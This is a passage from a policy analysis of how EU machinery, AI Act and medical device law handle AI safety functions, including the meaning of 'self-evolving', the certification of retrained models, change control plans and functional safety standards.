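Conventional software can enforce some of these rules. To keep a robot within its movement space, for example, a programmer can write a few lines that cut the power when the robot reaches a boundary, and a reviewer can check those lines. The records will help investigators after an accident. But Annex III sets no limit on how often a camera may miss a person. It requires that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations, which no camera-based detector can fully guarantee. If the state of the art does not permit full compliance, Annex III allows the maker to come as close as possible instead. This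 concession is sensible, but someone then has to decide whether the maker has come close enough.

Authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. This is a strong power when the machine has a conventional controller, but an inspector would learn more about a neural network from its weights and training data, which the provision does not mention.

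### Is a frozen model self-evolving?

Manufacturers normally train a person detector, fix its weights and install the same version in every machine, so the detector does not learn after installation. If it still counts as self-evolving, nearly every safety function based on machine learning needs assessment by a notified body. Otherwise, the AI entries in Part A cover only models that keep learning in use.

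The wording favours the narrow reading, because a model that cannot change does not evolve in the ordinary sense of the word. If lawmakers had meant every trained model, they could have written "using machine learning approaches" without "self-evolving". Annex III also refers to a machine's learning phase and to hazards from its intended evolution, which fits a machine that learns after it has been sold.

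The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading. According to the Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, these systems are in Part A because they depend on data, are opaque and act autonomously. A frozen model also depends on data and is just as opaque as one that is still learning. The narrow reading would exempt the systems that makers want to sell from the compulsory check. The two entries would then cover almost no systems, because Annex III forbids any learning that could create a hazard, and few makers would let a safety function rewrite itself in a factory anyway.

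Assessors have adopted the broad reading. The Danish institute, whose certification body is a notified body for machinery, notes that "self-evolving behaviour" has no official definition. Its working definition covers software that relies on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. Intertek (2025), an international testing company, also includes pre-trained networks and frozen reinforcement learning, mainly because it considers such systems inherently adaptable. That reason is not very convincing, since a frozen detector gives the same output for the same image every time. Both organisations sell assessments, so the broad reading brings them customers. The argument from purpose seems better, and it does not depend on their opinion.

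The sensor industry is less sure. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) treat both readings as possible and call for clarification. Without it, manufacturers cannot tell which category their product is in. Two of the researchers work at ifm electronic, a German maker of industrial sensors, and the others at the university DHBW Ravensburg.

The European Commission was expected to clarify the matter in its guide to the Machinery Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page last updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission has released four chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. At that date, ten weeks before the regulation applies, the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding even when it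 is finished. According to the minutes of an April 2025 meeting, the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the Commission told its machinery experts that only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of the law.

The maker of a camera sold separately will probably need a notified body for now, whether or not the camera counts as self-evolving. If it does not, it falls under Part B as a protective device that detects people, and its maker can do without a notified body only if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement. At the same meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. The Commission also confirmed that a late standard does not exempt makers of Part B products from outside assessment.

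For an embedded system, the choice of reading can determine whether an outside check is required. Mobile robots are not in Annex I, so on the narrow reading a robot maker could develop its own person detector, freeze it and declare it safe without one. A sensor company that sold the same model in a separate camera would probably need a notified body. Nothing about the danger to workers justifies that difference, which is another reason to prefer the broad reading.

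Few products are affected so far. The standards representative suggested that the committees had not taken up AI because few machines seemed to use it for safety. A robot maker designing its next model now still has to guess which reading of the rules applies. Wrongly choosing the narrow reading is the more expensive mistake, because the maker would have sold machines without a compulsory assessment and might have to withdraw them.

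### The new definition of a safety component

The AI Act has its own definition of a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, stress that only this definition counts when classifying an AI system under the Act, regardless of any definition in sector law. The Act's definition is broader than the Machinery Regulation's because it includes components that are not sold separately, and components that have no safety purpose but whose failure would be dangerous.

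In July 2026 the European Union slightly narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, because lawmakers thought the old wording could make too many systems high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

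Article 6(1b) removes most of the relief that Article 6(1a) appears to offer. A harmless convenience function would hardly have counted as a safety component under the old definition either. The clearest change concerns property, which the general definition still mentions but Article 6(1b) does not. The maker of a stock-sorting model whose failure could crush parcels but not people can now argue more easily that the model is not a safety component.

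A person-detecting camera on a robot clearly qualifies as a safety component on both grounds, because its purpose is to prevent injuries and its failure endangers workers. The Commission's draft gives AI-based collision detection in machinery as an example, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy.

A route optimiser is harder to classify. Suppose a model chooses the robot's path through the warehouse to deliver as many boxes per hour as possible. That is performance optimisation, so Article 6(1a) excludes it unless its failure would endanger someone. If a separate laser scanner stops the robot for people on any route, a bad route seems to only delay deliveries. But if the optimiser also has to keep a loaded robot off a ramp where it could tip over, and nothing else prevents this, Article 6(1b) applies.

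Even the version with the scanner is not entirely clear. Suppose the scanner fails to stop the robot for one person in 100,000, and the robot meets ten people a day. It will fail to stop for someone about once every 27 years. If a faulty optimiser keeps sending the robot past the canteen, where it meets a hundred people a day, this will happen about once every three years. In its draft, the European Commission describes endangerment as an increase in hazard and requires more than a theoretical possibility, but sets no threshold. An optimiser that multiplies the risk by ten arguably endangers people, although most engineers would probably look only at the scanner when classifying the optimiser.

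The classification of a maintenance predictor depends on the part it monitors. Under the Commission's draft, systems that detect when safety-related parts need replacement have a safety function, and this includes a model that detects worn brakes. A model that predicts when a conveyor's bearings will wear out, to avoid stoppages, serves efficiency.

A maker cannot avoid this just by advertising the brake model as a way to save money on servicing. The maker determines the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material, but these descriptions do not change what happens when the model fails. If technicians still inspect the brakes every 500 hours, a missed warning leaves workers about as safe as they were without the model. If the maker's instructions replace the fixed inspections with the model's predictions, the robot may not stop after a missed warning,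 and Article 6(1b) applies.

A safety component is high-risk under the AI Act only if the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment, which for machinery depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation and the meaning of "self-evolving". The optimiser that keeps the robot off the ramp is a safety component under the AI Act because its failure is dangerous. But the AI entries in Part A of Annex I cover only systems that ensure a safety function, which the Machinery Regulation defines as one that serves to fulfil a protective measure. If the maker treats the optimiser purely as navigation software, the robot does not need a notified body because of the optimiser, and the optimiser is probably not high-risk. The general rule that control errors must not create hazards still applies, but the maker alone judges whether the robot complies.

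### From direct AI Act duties to delegated acts

In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so makers no longer face the direct duties they had been expecting. Instead, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, a much firmer instruction than the one for aviation. These must reflect the Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the Act.

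From 20 January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, a period that may exceed 18 months, workers will depend on the Machinery Regulation as it stands. Notified bodies will check the AI systems in Part A, every machine will have to meet Annex III, and authorities will be able to order unsafe machines off the market. A maker that has reason to believe its machine breaks the rules and endangers people must correct the problem and tell the authorities immediately. During this period, no machinery rules will specifically cover the quality of training data or require makers to monitor systematically how their models perform after sale.

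This interval would exist even without the move to Section B, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements also start on 2 August 2028 for products that stayed in Section A. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027, so the postponement deprived workers of up to a year of additional protection. The move will reduce their protection further only if the delegated acts are late or weak.

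Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk AI system in a machine is presumed to meet Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI if it complies with them. This will be of limited help because the AI Act's standards are themselves late, which was one of the reasons for the postponement. It is also unclear which parts of the present Annex III the presumption would cover, since they refer to self-evolving behaviour and not to high-risk AI.

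Makers of Section A products got a different kind of relief under the new Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where they may disregard particular AI Act duties because sector law already provides equal or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. Lifts, for example, are still in Section A. If a company sells the same person-detecting camera for lift doors and for robots, and the camera is high-risk in both uses, the Commission must remove duties for the lift camera that the lift rules already cover and add duties for the robot camera that do not yet exist. If it did neither, the lift camera would have to meet all the AI Act's requirements from August 2028, and the robot camera would have to meet none of them.

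### Was the move a good idea?

The argument for the change is that makers would otherwise have had to follow two laws on the same subjects. Both require a risk assessment, technical documentation and records of what the system did. Under the combined procedure that Locherer and colleagues described before the change, a notified body would first have assessed the sensor under the Machinery Regulation, then examined the AI documentation and datasets under the AI Act, with access to the model and further tests if necessary. At the Commission's meeting in April 2025, Ireland asked whether a machine with AI would need two notified bodies, one for each law, and nobody could give a definite answer. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, expects in its commentary *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a maker will in principle no longer need a separate assessment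 under each law.

The saving may be smaller than this suggests. The AI Act already let manufacturers build its risk and quality management requirements into their existing systems, and the combined procedure ended in a single declaration of conformity. Lawmakers could have dealt with the remaining duplication through Article 2(13), as they did for lifts and pressure equipment.

EUROGIP also points out that the effect of the move depends on what the delegated acts contain, which is the main argument against the move. The AI Act's requirements are known, though vague in places, but a company designing a robot for sale in late 2028 cannot yet read the rules the robot will have to meet. The timetable is also tight. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this to four, so the Commission has to finish by about the beginning of April 2028 to be sure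 of meeting its deadline. If the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's requirements do not apply instead.

The list of what the delegated acts must reflect also leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for companies that use high-risk AI. For example, employers must assign competent people to oversee the system and inform workers before using it. The Machinery Regulation applies to those who make and sell machines, so these duties may disappear for AI in machinery. National workplace safety rules partly fill this gap, but they differ between countries.

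On balance, one set of rules for a machine is better than two, provided the Commission carries over the substance of the AI Act in time. Lawmakers could have removed most of the risk by keeping machinery in Section A until the delegated acts applied.

### Certifying an AI safety sensor

Even good delegated acts will not specify how much evidence is enough for a notified body. Locherer and colleagues tried to work out how a manufacturer could get an AI-based safety sensor certified. They did not build a sensor or take one through certification, so their proposals are untested.

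They found that two conventional steps do not work for a trained model: tracing requirements to parts of the system, and testing against a fixed catalogue. For example, an assessor may check whether a sensor detects a black cylinder. This is a good test for a conventional laser scanner, because a dark surface reflects little light, and a scanner that detects the cylinder should also detect a brighter object of the same size. Passing the test gives no such assurance for a trained model. The model may have learned to recognise black cylinders, especially if its maker knew the catalogue and put cylinders in the training data, and still miss a kneeling worker.

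The team proposes what it calls an efficient assurance argument, a safety case that an assessor can judge by examining its claims, reasoning and evidence separately, without testing the whole system again. The claims have to be precise enough to measure, such as "in light above 100 lux, the camera detects a standing adult within four metres in at least 99.9% of images" rather than "the camera detects people reliably". Supporting the first claim at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent images without a miss. The maker should also prefer simple models and small networks, which assessors can understand and for which some formal methods exist. Companies could share a catalogue of which models work well for which tasks and surroundings.

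After sale, the maker would watch indicators that show whether the claims still hold. In the paper's example, an alarm goes off if a person detector misses someone in five successive frames. If the detector missed 1% of frames at random, five misses in a row would occur about once in ten years at 30 frames a second, even with a person always in view. Frequent alarms would show that the misses are not random and that the model fails on certain people or in certain light.

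A detector can infer that it briefly missed a worker if it detects the same person before and after the gap, but not if it never detects that person at all. To catch those misses, the robot would need a second sensor that works differently, and a maker that has to install one anyway might prefer to base the safety function on it.

For the assessment itself, the team suggests that notified bodies could supervise a project closely as it proceeds, draw up a list of well-understood models, or test with representative data that the maker has never seen. Unseen data seems the most useful of these because it directly prevents a model from memorising the test, but it works only while it stays unseen. If a maker fails, learns which images caused the failure and returns with a retrained model, it has begun to train on the test. The notified body would therefore need a steady supply of new images.

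Large companies can spread the cost of such methods over many products. Locherer and colleagues expect smaller ones to struggle to find the money and staff. Monitoring also requires the customer's cooperation, and a factory owner may not want a sensor company to collect data from its production floor for as long as the machine runs.

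## Changes after approval: medical devices and models that keep learning

A sensor company that monitors its product in factories may find that the model misses kneeling workers. Retraining can fix this, but the notified body has not assessed the retrained model. Medical devices show the problem most clearly, because hospitals already use many trained models and the models' makers want to keep improving them.

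Approval works best for a design that stays the same. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, writes that the traditional assessment of medical devices is all about reproducing the same result. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on CT scans of the lungs. In a test on 500 patients with confirmed lung cancer, it found the tumour in 450 of them, or 90%. That figure applies to the model's weights at the time of the test and to scans like those tested, and either can change after the sale.

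| Case | What happens to the lung-scan detector | Main safeguard today |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model in changing conditions | Hospitals buy new scanners, but the weights stay the same | The maker's monitoring after sale |
| Periodic retraining | The maker releases a new version every year | The notified body's review of significant changes |
| Updates planned in advance | The maker retrains within limits that the notified body accepted at the start | The notified body's assessment of the plan |
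| Learning during use | Each hospital's copy adjusts its own weights | Notified bodies normally refuse to certify it |

### What the notified body examines

Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Devices Regulation, has applied since May 2021 and sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from low to high risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The lung-scan detector can send a patient to surgery, so class IIb seems right, although an assessor could argue for class III because a missed cancer can kill. A device's class does not depend on whether its model learns, so makers avoid the argument over "self-evolving behaviour" that arises with machinery.

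Every device in class IIa or above needs a notified body, which audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews technical files. Each file includes a clinical evaluation, the evidence that the device works in patients and benefits them. But for class IIa and most of class IIb, the notified body reads only a sample of the files. MDCG (2025), a set of answers from the member states' Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board, confirms that these sampling rules also apply to AI. If a manufacturer sells ten similar class IIb detectors, the notified body may issue the certificate after reading the file for only one of them.

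*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (Team-NB and IG-NB, 2024) is a 28-page questionnaire that lists what assessors ask about a trained model. IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies, first published it in November 2020. Team-NB, the European association, joined for the version of 14 November 2024. Assessors ask, for example, whether the training data match the real patients, whether the maker can reproduce its test results, why it did not use a simpler model, and whether users check the results or trust them blindly.

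Team-NB and IG-NB acknowledge that their requirements apply to the maker's processes and not to the product. For example, they set no minimum share of tumours that a detector must find. EASA's learning assurance relies on process in much the same way, but medical assessors have a big advantage because nobody expects a lung-scan detector to fail less than once in a billion hours. If a detector finds 450 of 500 tumours, its true detection rate is very probably between 87% and 92%, and the maker can establish that before sale. The assurance gap in medicine is therefore less about very rare failures than about whether a measured rate stays accurate.

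### A frozen model in a changing hospital

A device's performance at approval may not last. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial detector on past X-rays from a British screening programme. At its default setting, the detector would have recalled 48% of women for further examination, whereas the programme had recalled 5%. After a software upgrade to the X-ray machines, the detector's recall rate roughly tripled, although the detector itself had not changed.

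The detector's design stayed the same, so a change like this does not lead to a new review. It should instead be detected through post-market surveillance, in which the manufacturer systematically collects and analyses experience with a device after sale. The Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices* makes the manufacturer responsible for having sufficient evidence throughout the product's lifetime. In their questionnaire, Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer's surveillance plan covers two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as with a new scanner. Concept drift is a change in the right answer, for example because doctors adopt a new rule on how large a nodule must be before they follow it up.

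Some drift is easy to notice. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 patients a year and the detector flags 30% of them. If a scanner upgrade raises that to 45%, the maker can see the change within days, without knowing which patients have cancer.

A loss of sensitivity is much harder to see. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients have lung cancer, and the share of tumours that the detector finds drops from 90% to 80%. It now misses 20 cancers a year instead of 10, but it also produces only ten fewer flags out of 3,000, and that total ordinarily varies by about 90 in either direction. To detect the drop, the maker needs confirmed diagnoses, which the hospital holds. A patient whose tumour both the software and the radiologist missed may not get a diagnosis for a year or more.

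Incident reports do not help much either. The maker has already disclosed that the detector misses one tumour in ten, so a radiologist who catches a miss has little reason to report it. Makers must update a safety report at least once a year for class IIb devices and at least every two years for class IIa devices. By comparison, Tesla has to report to RDW on its driving software every month.

### When a retrained version needs approval

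The Medical Devices Regulation requires approval for changes that could affect a device's safety and performance. Retraining is meant to affect performance, so on a literal reading nearly every new version would need approval. Team-NB and IG-NB are less strict. They consider that changes through learning may count as significant, and require a new assessment, if the changes "exceed a threshold", but do not specify the threshold.

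The most detailed official examples of which changes count as significant are in MDCG's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), also known as MDCG 2020-3. They apply only to legacy devices, which were approved under the old directives and may still be sold until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class. If a maker significantly changes a legacy device's design or intended purpose, the device loses this extension and the maker has to certify the changed device under the new regulation.

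For software, MDCG treats the following as not significant, provided the balance of benefit and risk does not get worse:

- correcting an error so that the device meets its original specification again
- security updates and faster responses
- a new language or layout that adds no function.

A new medical function or a major change to the architecture is significant. It is less clear when a change to an algorithm is significant. In the text, it is significant if it affects how the device works or is controlled and may alter the diagnosis or therapy, but the accompanying flowchart classifies any "change of an algorithm" as significant.

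Suppose the maker retrains the lung-scan detector on more scans but keeps the same network architecture. The change is significant under the flowchart if new weights count as a new algorithm. It is probably significant under the text too, since a retrained detector will mark some scans differently, which may alter a diagnosis. But if the detector had fallen to 80% on new scanners and retraining brought it back to 90%, the maker could argue that it had only restored the original specification. MDCG makes the maker responsible for justifying its answer and advises it to ask the notified body when in doubt.

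Retrained models need review because a new version can perform better overall but worse for some patients. Suppose the new version finds 460 of 500 tumours, up from 450. It might have found 25 that the old version missed, and missed 15 that the old version found. Those 15 patients are worse off, and they may have something in common, such as a particular scanner. The overall improvement is also uncertain. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real improvement of this size, the maker would need about 1,600 patients with cancer.

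However, the rule has a perverse effect on some legacy devices. Those in class I under the old directive were declared safe by their makers, without a notified body. A maker can keep selling such a device without outside review, but loses that right if it significantly improves the device. The rule therefore keeps useful improvements from patients as well as protecting them from bad updates.

### Device law and the AI Act together

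The AI Act will add its own rules on changes when its high-risk requirements start to apply to medical devices in August 2028.

MDCG's June 2025 answers, published as MDCG 2025-6, describe how this should work. The device's class helps determine whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk, but high-risk status does not change the class. The lung-scan detector is high-risk in any class from IIa up. The maker compiles one technical file and may run one quality system for both laws. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during the assessment that device law already requires.

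A hospital that develops a detector for its own patients can avoid all this if it meets the conditions for in-house devices. It then needs no notified body, so its detector is not high-risk, even though a bad update poses the same danger to patients. The MDCG recognises that in-house AI carries risks and promises further guidance.

The AI Act should help with monitoring. Hospitals will have to watch how a high-risk system performs and inform the maker where relevant. The maker must also look for interactions with other AI systems where relevant. For example, an update to a program that sharpens scans before the detector receives them could cause drift.

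The transition gives makers another incentive to put off useful retraining, because retraining could bring a device under the new high-risk rules. According to MDCG, a device already on the market when those rules start to apply comes under them only once its design changes significantly. MDCG's answers still give the original date of August 2027, but after the postponement the date would be August 2028.

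### Updates planned in advance

A maker can avoid a new review of every version by getting approval in advance for how it will change the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected effects. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has taken up the idea in a guideline, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

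For the lung-scan detector, a plan could allow new weights and additional training scans from listed scanners, but not a new architecture or use on children. Each version would have to find at least 90% of tumours in a new test set and do no worse than the original on any scanner model. If a version failed in service, the maker would restore the previous one within a day.

The notified body has to check such a plan for loopholes. If each version may be one point worse than the one before, ten updates can take the detector from 90% to 80% without breaking the plan, so each version should be compared with the original. The maker could also keep trying until a candidate passes by luck. If ten candidates are no better than the current version and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts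 or require new test data for each.

The AI Act allows makers to plan changes in advance. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the maker did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. MDCG concludes that a planned change should not count as a change to the certified device under the Medical Devices Regulation either. This conclusion is sensible, but its legal basis is weak because MDCG's answers are not binding, the current device law does not provide for change plans, and the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems does not yet apply. Today, a maker who wants to use a change plan needs its notified body to accept it.

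### Devices that learn in use

In October 2023, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that IG-NB considered AI that keeps learning in the field to be in principle not certifiable. The joint questionnaire by Team-NB and IG-NB from November 2024 is slightly less strict. Notified bodies "do not consider medical devices based on such models to be 'certifiable'", it states, unless the maker ensures that the device operates safely within the scope of its validation. They take this position because makers have found it difficult to prove that such devices conform. A minor revision of the questionnaire from December 2024 was still current on 30 June 2026, according to a list by Team-NB (2026).

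The position is well founded. If 200 hospitals each have a copy that learns from local corrections, there will soon be 200 different detectors, and the maker's original test will not apply to any of them. A hospital with 100 lung cancer patients a year would need five years to repeat that test on its own copy, by which time the copy would have changed again. Learning can also reinforce mistakes, for example when a busy radiologist accepts a wrong result without checking and the software treats this as confirmation.

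The exception leaves room for limited kinds of learning. For example, each copy could adjust the score at which it raises a flag, provided the maker has validated the entire range of settings a hospital could reach. A copy could also learn in the background, with its results hidden until the maker has tested and released the new weights. But that amounts to periodic retraining by the maker rather than learning in use. EASA's proposed rule for aviation prescribes much the same.

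The MDCG discusses high-risk devices that "continue to learn" as if they could be certified, which seems to contradict the notified bodies' position. The two positions are compatible if the planned changes stay within what the manufacturer has validated. Neither document shows how a manufacturer could validate open-ended learning.

### How much evidence is public

Outsiders have little official information for judging an approved detector or its updates. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, makers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. The maker of a class IIb detector gives its periodic safety report to the notified body, and to authorities on request, but does not have to publish it.

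Scientific journals fill part of the gap. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen and colleagues (2025) found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 AI products with a CE mark, up from 36% of 100 products in a similar review in 2020. But most of the studies measured accuracy, and only 31% of the products had evidence on more demanding questions, such as whether they changed doctors' decisions, improved patient outcomes or saved hospitals money. Only 16% of the studies were prospective, meaning the researchers planned them before collecting the data.

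The notified body may have seen unpublished results, but without published studies, a hospital choosing between two detectors often cannot compare them. Published studies also go out of date quickly. If a detector has been retrained three times since a 2022 study, a reader cannot tell how much of the study still holds. De Vries and colleagues could show the effect of an equipment upgrade because they had three years of images and the women's diagnoses. Nobody routinely publishes such figures for each detector and version, so very little is known about how most of these products perform after launch.

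### The proposed revision of device law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 16 December 2025, would broadly revise device law. It would require notified bodies to sort changes into three groups: those that need no notification, those the maker must report but that need no approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the maker and the notified body would also agree on a change control plan. The maker could then carry out the agreed changes without seeking fresh approval, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. This would give change plans the legal basis they lack today. But 51 notified bodies are designated under the Medical Devices Regulation, and without common examples they may sort the same retraining differently.

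The European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Parliament and the Council rejected this part. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, they agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep medical devices in Section A.

The rest of the revision is still a proposal. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's public health committee has set out its position. The committee kept most of the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text.

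Several other parts of the proposal would affect the lung-scan detector. Some software would drop to a lower risk class. Notified bodies would review fewer technical files, in some cases one for a maker's entire portfolio. Makers would update their safety reports less often. They would also have 30 days instead of 15 to report a serious incident, unless it involved death, serious deterioration in health or a threat to public health. Audits could take place every two years if there were no safety issues.

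Certificates now expire after at most five years. The Commission's plan would remove that limit and instead have notified bodies carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk. For trained models, a review that responds to drift could be better than a fixed expiry date if it happens often enough. Taylor (2026) reports in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* that Team-NB has suggested changes to this part of the plan.

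### What a delay costs

The European Commission argues that excessive requirements also harm patients, because makers delay devices or withdraw them. It estimates that its simplifications would save more than €3 billion a year. Delaying an update can harm patients too. If hospitals use the detector on 10,000 lung cancer patients a year, and a new version finds 2% more of the tumours, then during a nine-month review the old version misses about 150 tumours that the new one would have found. Radiologists will catch some of these, but probably not all.

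A harmful update has a cost too, and the balance depends on how soon somebody notices it. Suppose nine updates in ten raise the share of tumours found by two percentage points, and one in ten lowers it by ten points. Suppose also that a review takes nine months and stops every harmful update. Over two years, the average gain per update would be:

- 0.8 points if the maker releases updates at once and nobody notices the harmful ones
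- 1.1 points if a notified body reviews every update first
- 1.7 points if the maker releases updates at once and withdraws harmful ones after three months.

With these invented but not unreasonable figures, immediate release is better than review as long as the maker withdraws a harmful update within about 16 months. Withdrawal could take longer than that, because a missed tumour may take a year to come to light and the maker may not analyse it until the next annual report. Testing under a good change plan would make immediate release safer by stopping many harmful updates beforehand.

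Faster updates therefore need closer monitoring, and the Commission's proposal is weakest here. It would speed up updates while making safety reports and, in many cases, audits less frequent. Lawmakers could keep the benefit of change plans but require a maker that updates a model without fresh approval to compare the model's results with confirmed diagnoses at a few hospitals and publish the figures for every version.

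## Standards and the presumption of conformity

Notified bodies have no common examples for judging a retrained tumour detector. EU product law normally settles such questions in harmonised standards, which work well for mechanical and electrical products. For example, the Lifts Directive requires motorised doors to have a device that prevents crushing while they move. That requirement is too general to test a lift against, so the lift standard EN 81-20 specifies that a light curtain must cover the doorway from 25 mm to 1,600 mm above the sill and detect an obstacle 50 mm in diameter. An engineer can check this by holding a 50 mm rod in the doorway at different heights and seeing whether the doors reopen.

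### From a legal duty to a test

The Commission starts the process with a request to the European standards bodies, CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC. The request lists the legal provisions that need standards and sets deadlines. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the steps that follow. Experts from national delegations draft the text in a technical committee, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex matches the clauses to articles of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. The national standards bodies then comment on the draft in an enquiry and usually hold a formal vote on the final text.

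According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, the Commission reviews the substance of each published standard and cites it in the Official Journal only if it reflects the law accurately. A published standard has no legal effect until it is cited. From then on, a maker who follows it benefits from the presumption of conformity.

The presumption shifts the burden of justification from the maker to the authority. A maker may protect the doorway without following EN 81-20, but it then has to defend its own method in detail. If it follows the standard, an authority that considers the doors dangerous has to explain why the standard was not enough. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so meeting a standard for the doors creates no presumption about the brakes.

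### What a usable AI standard needs

Suppose a company replaces the light curtain with a camera and a trained model that recognises hands, feet and walking sticks. The rod test now shows very little, for the same reason that a black cylinder is a poor test of an AI safety sensor: the model may have learned to recognise rods. A usable clause would have to fix the conditions, the required success rate, the statistical confidence and the source of the test cases. It might read:

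*In light from 50 to 1,000 lux, the doors shall reopen in at least 99.9% of closings in which a hand, foot or walking stick is in the doorway. The laboratory shall show this at 95% confidence, in closings that it stages itself.*

About 3,000 varied closings without a failure would satisfy this clause. At one a minute, that is 50 hours of work for a laboratory.

The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, by contrast, requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its scope in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the opening pages. Suppose one lift company decides that its camera may miss 1% of obstructions and another allows 0.01%. Both could have a complete risk management file, but in a busy lift, where someone is in the way of the doors 25 times a day, the first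 camera would miss a person every four days on average and the second every 400 days.

A process requirement of this kind still has some value. The draft requires a test plan, a risk management file and a review of information from use, so an assessor can discover that a company never tested its camera in the dark. Makers must also take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account, which gives the assessor grounds to question a target of 99%. But where the state of the art is disputed, as it is for most trained models, the assessor has little basis for questioning the target.

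### AI in the older functional safety standards

Standards for safety-related software mentioned AI long before the AI Act. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software design techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4. EN 50128, the rail software standard, advises against it from SIL 1 up. Neither standard bans the technique, and under IEC 61508 developers can use it if they justify the choice during safety planning and agree their reasons with the assessor.

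These entries concern software that forecasts faults in a running system and chooses how to respond, using rules that engineers can derive from the specification. That describes the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s much better than a network that finds people in images. Engineers often cite the entries as a rejection of machine learning, but read literally, the two standards do not address perception models.

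Deleting the entry on AI would not make a pedestrian detector any easier to approve, because the traceability that the standards call for is a bigger obstacle.

### Sorting AI by technology and use

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), was the first international document to deal with the subject at length. It covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

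TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. A very small model might qualify if they can check its every output. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

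A second scale describes how engineers use the technology. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations for a train.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can decide what the function does | Brakes when it detects a person on the track |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make that decision | Looks for signs of a failing brake sensor |
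| B1 | Development tool that can decide how the function behaves | Generates the brake control logic |
| B2 | Development tool without that power | Suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Plans speeds, and so changes how often emergency braking is needed |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept separate from it | Controls the air conditioning |

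The two scales together determine how much work is needed. An air-conditioning model needs no special safety evidence if engineers can show that it is separate. A model that brakes for people needs all the additional methods that Class II calls for, and if it belongs to Class III, TR 5469 offers no way to justify it.

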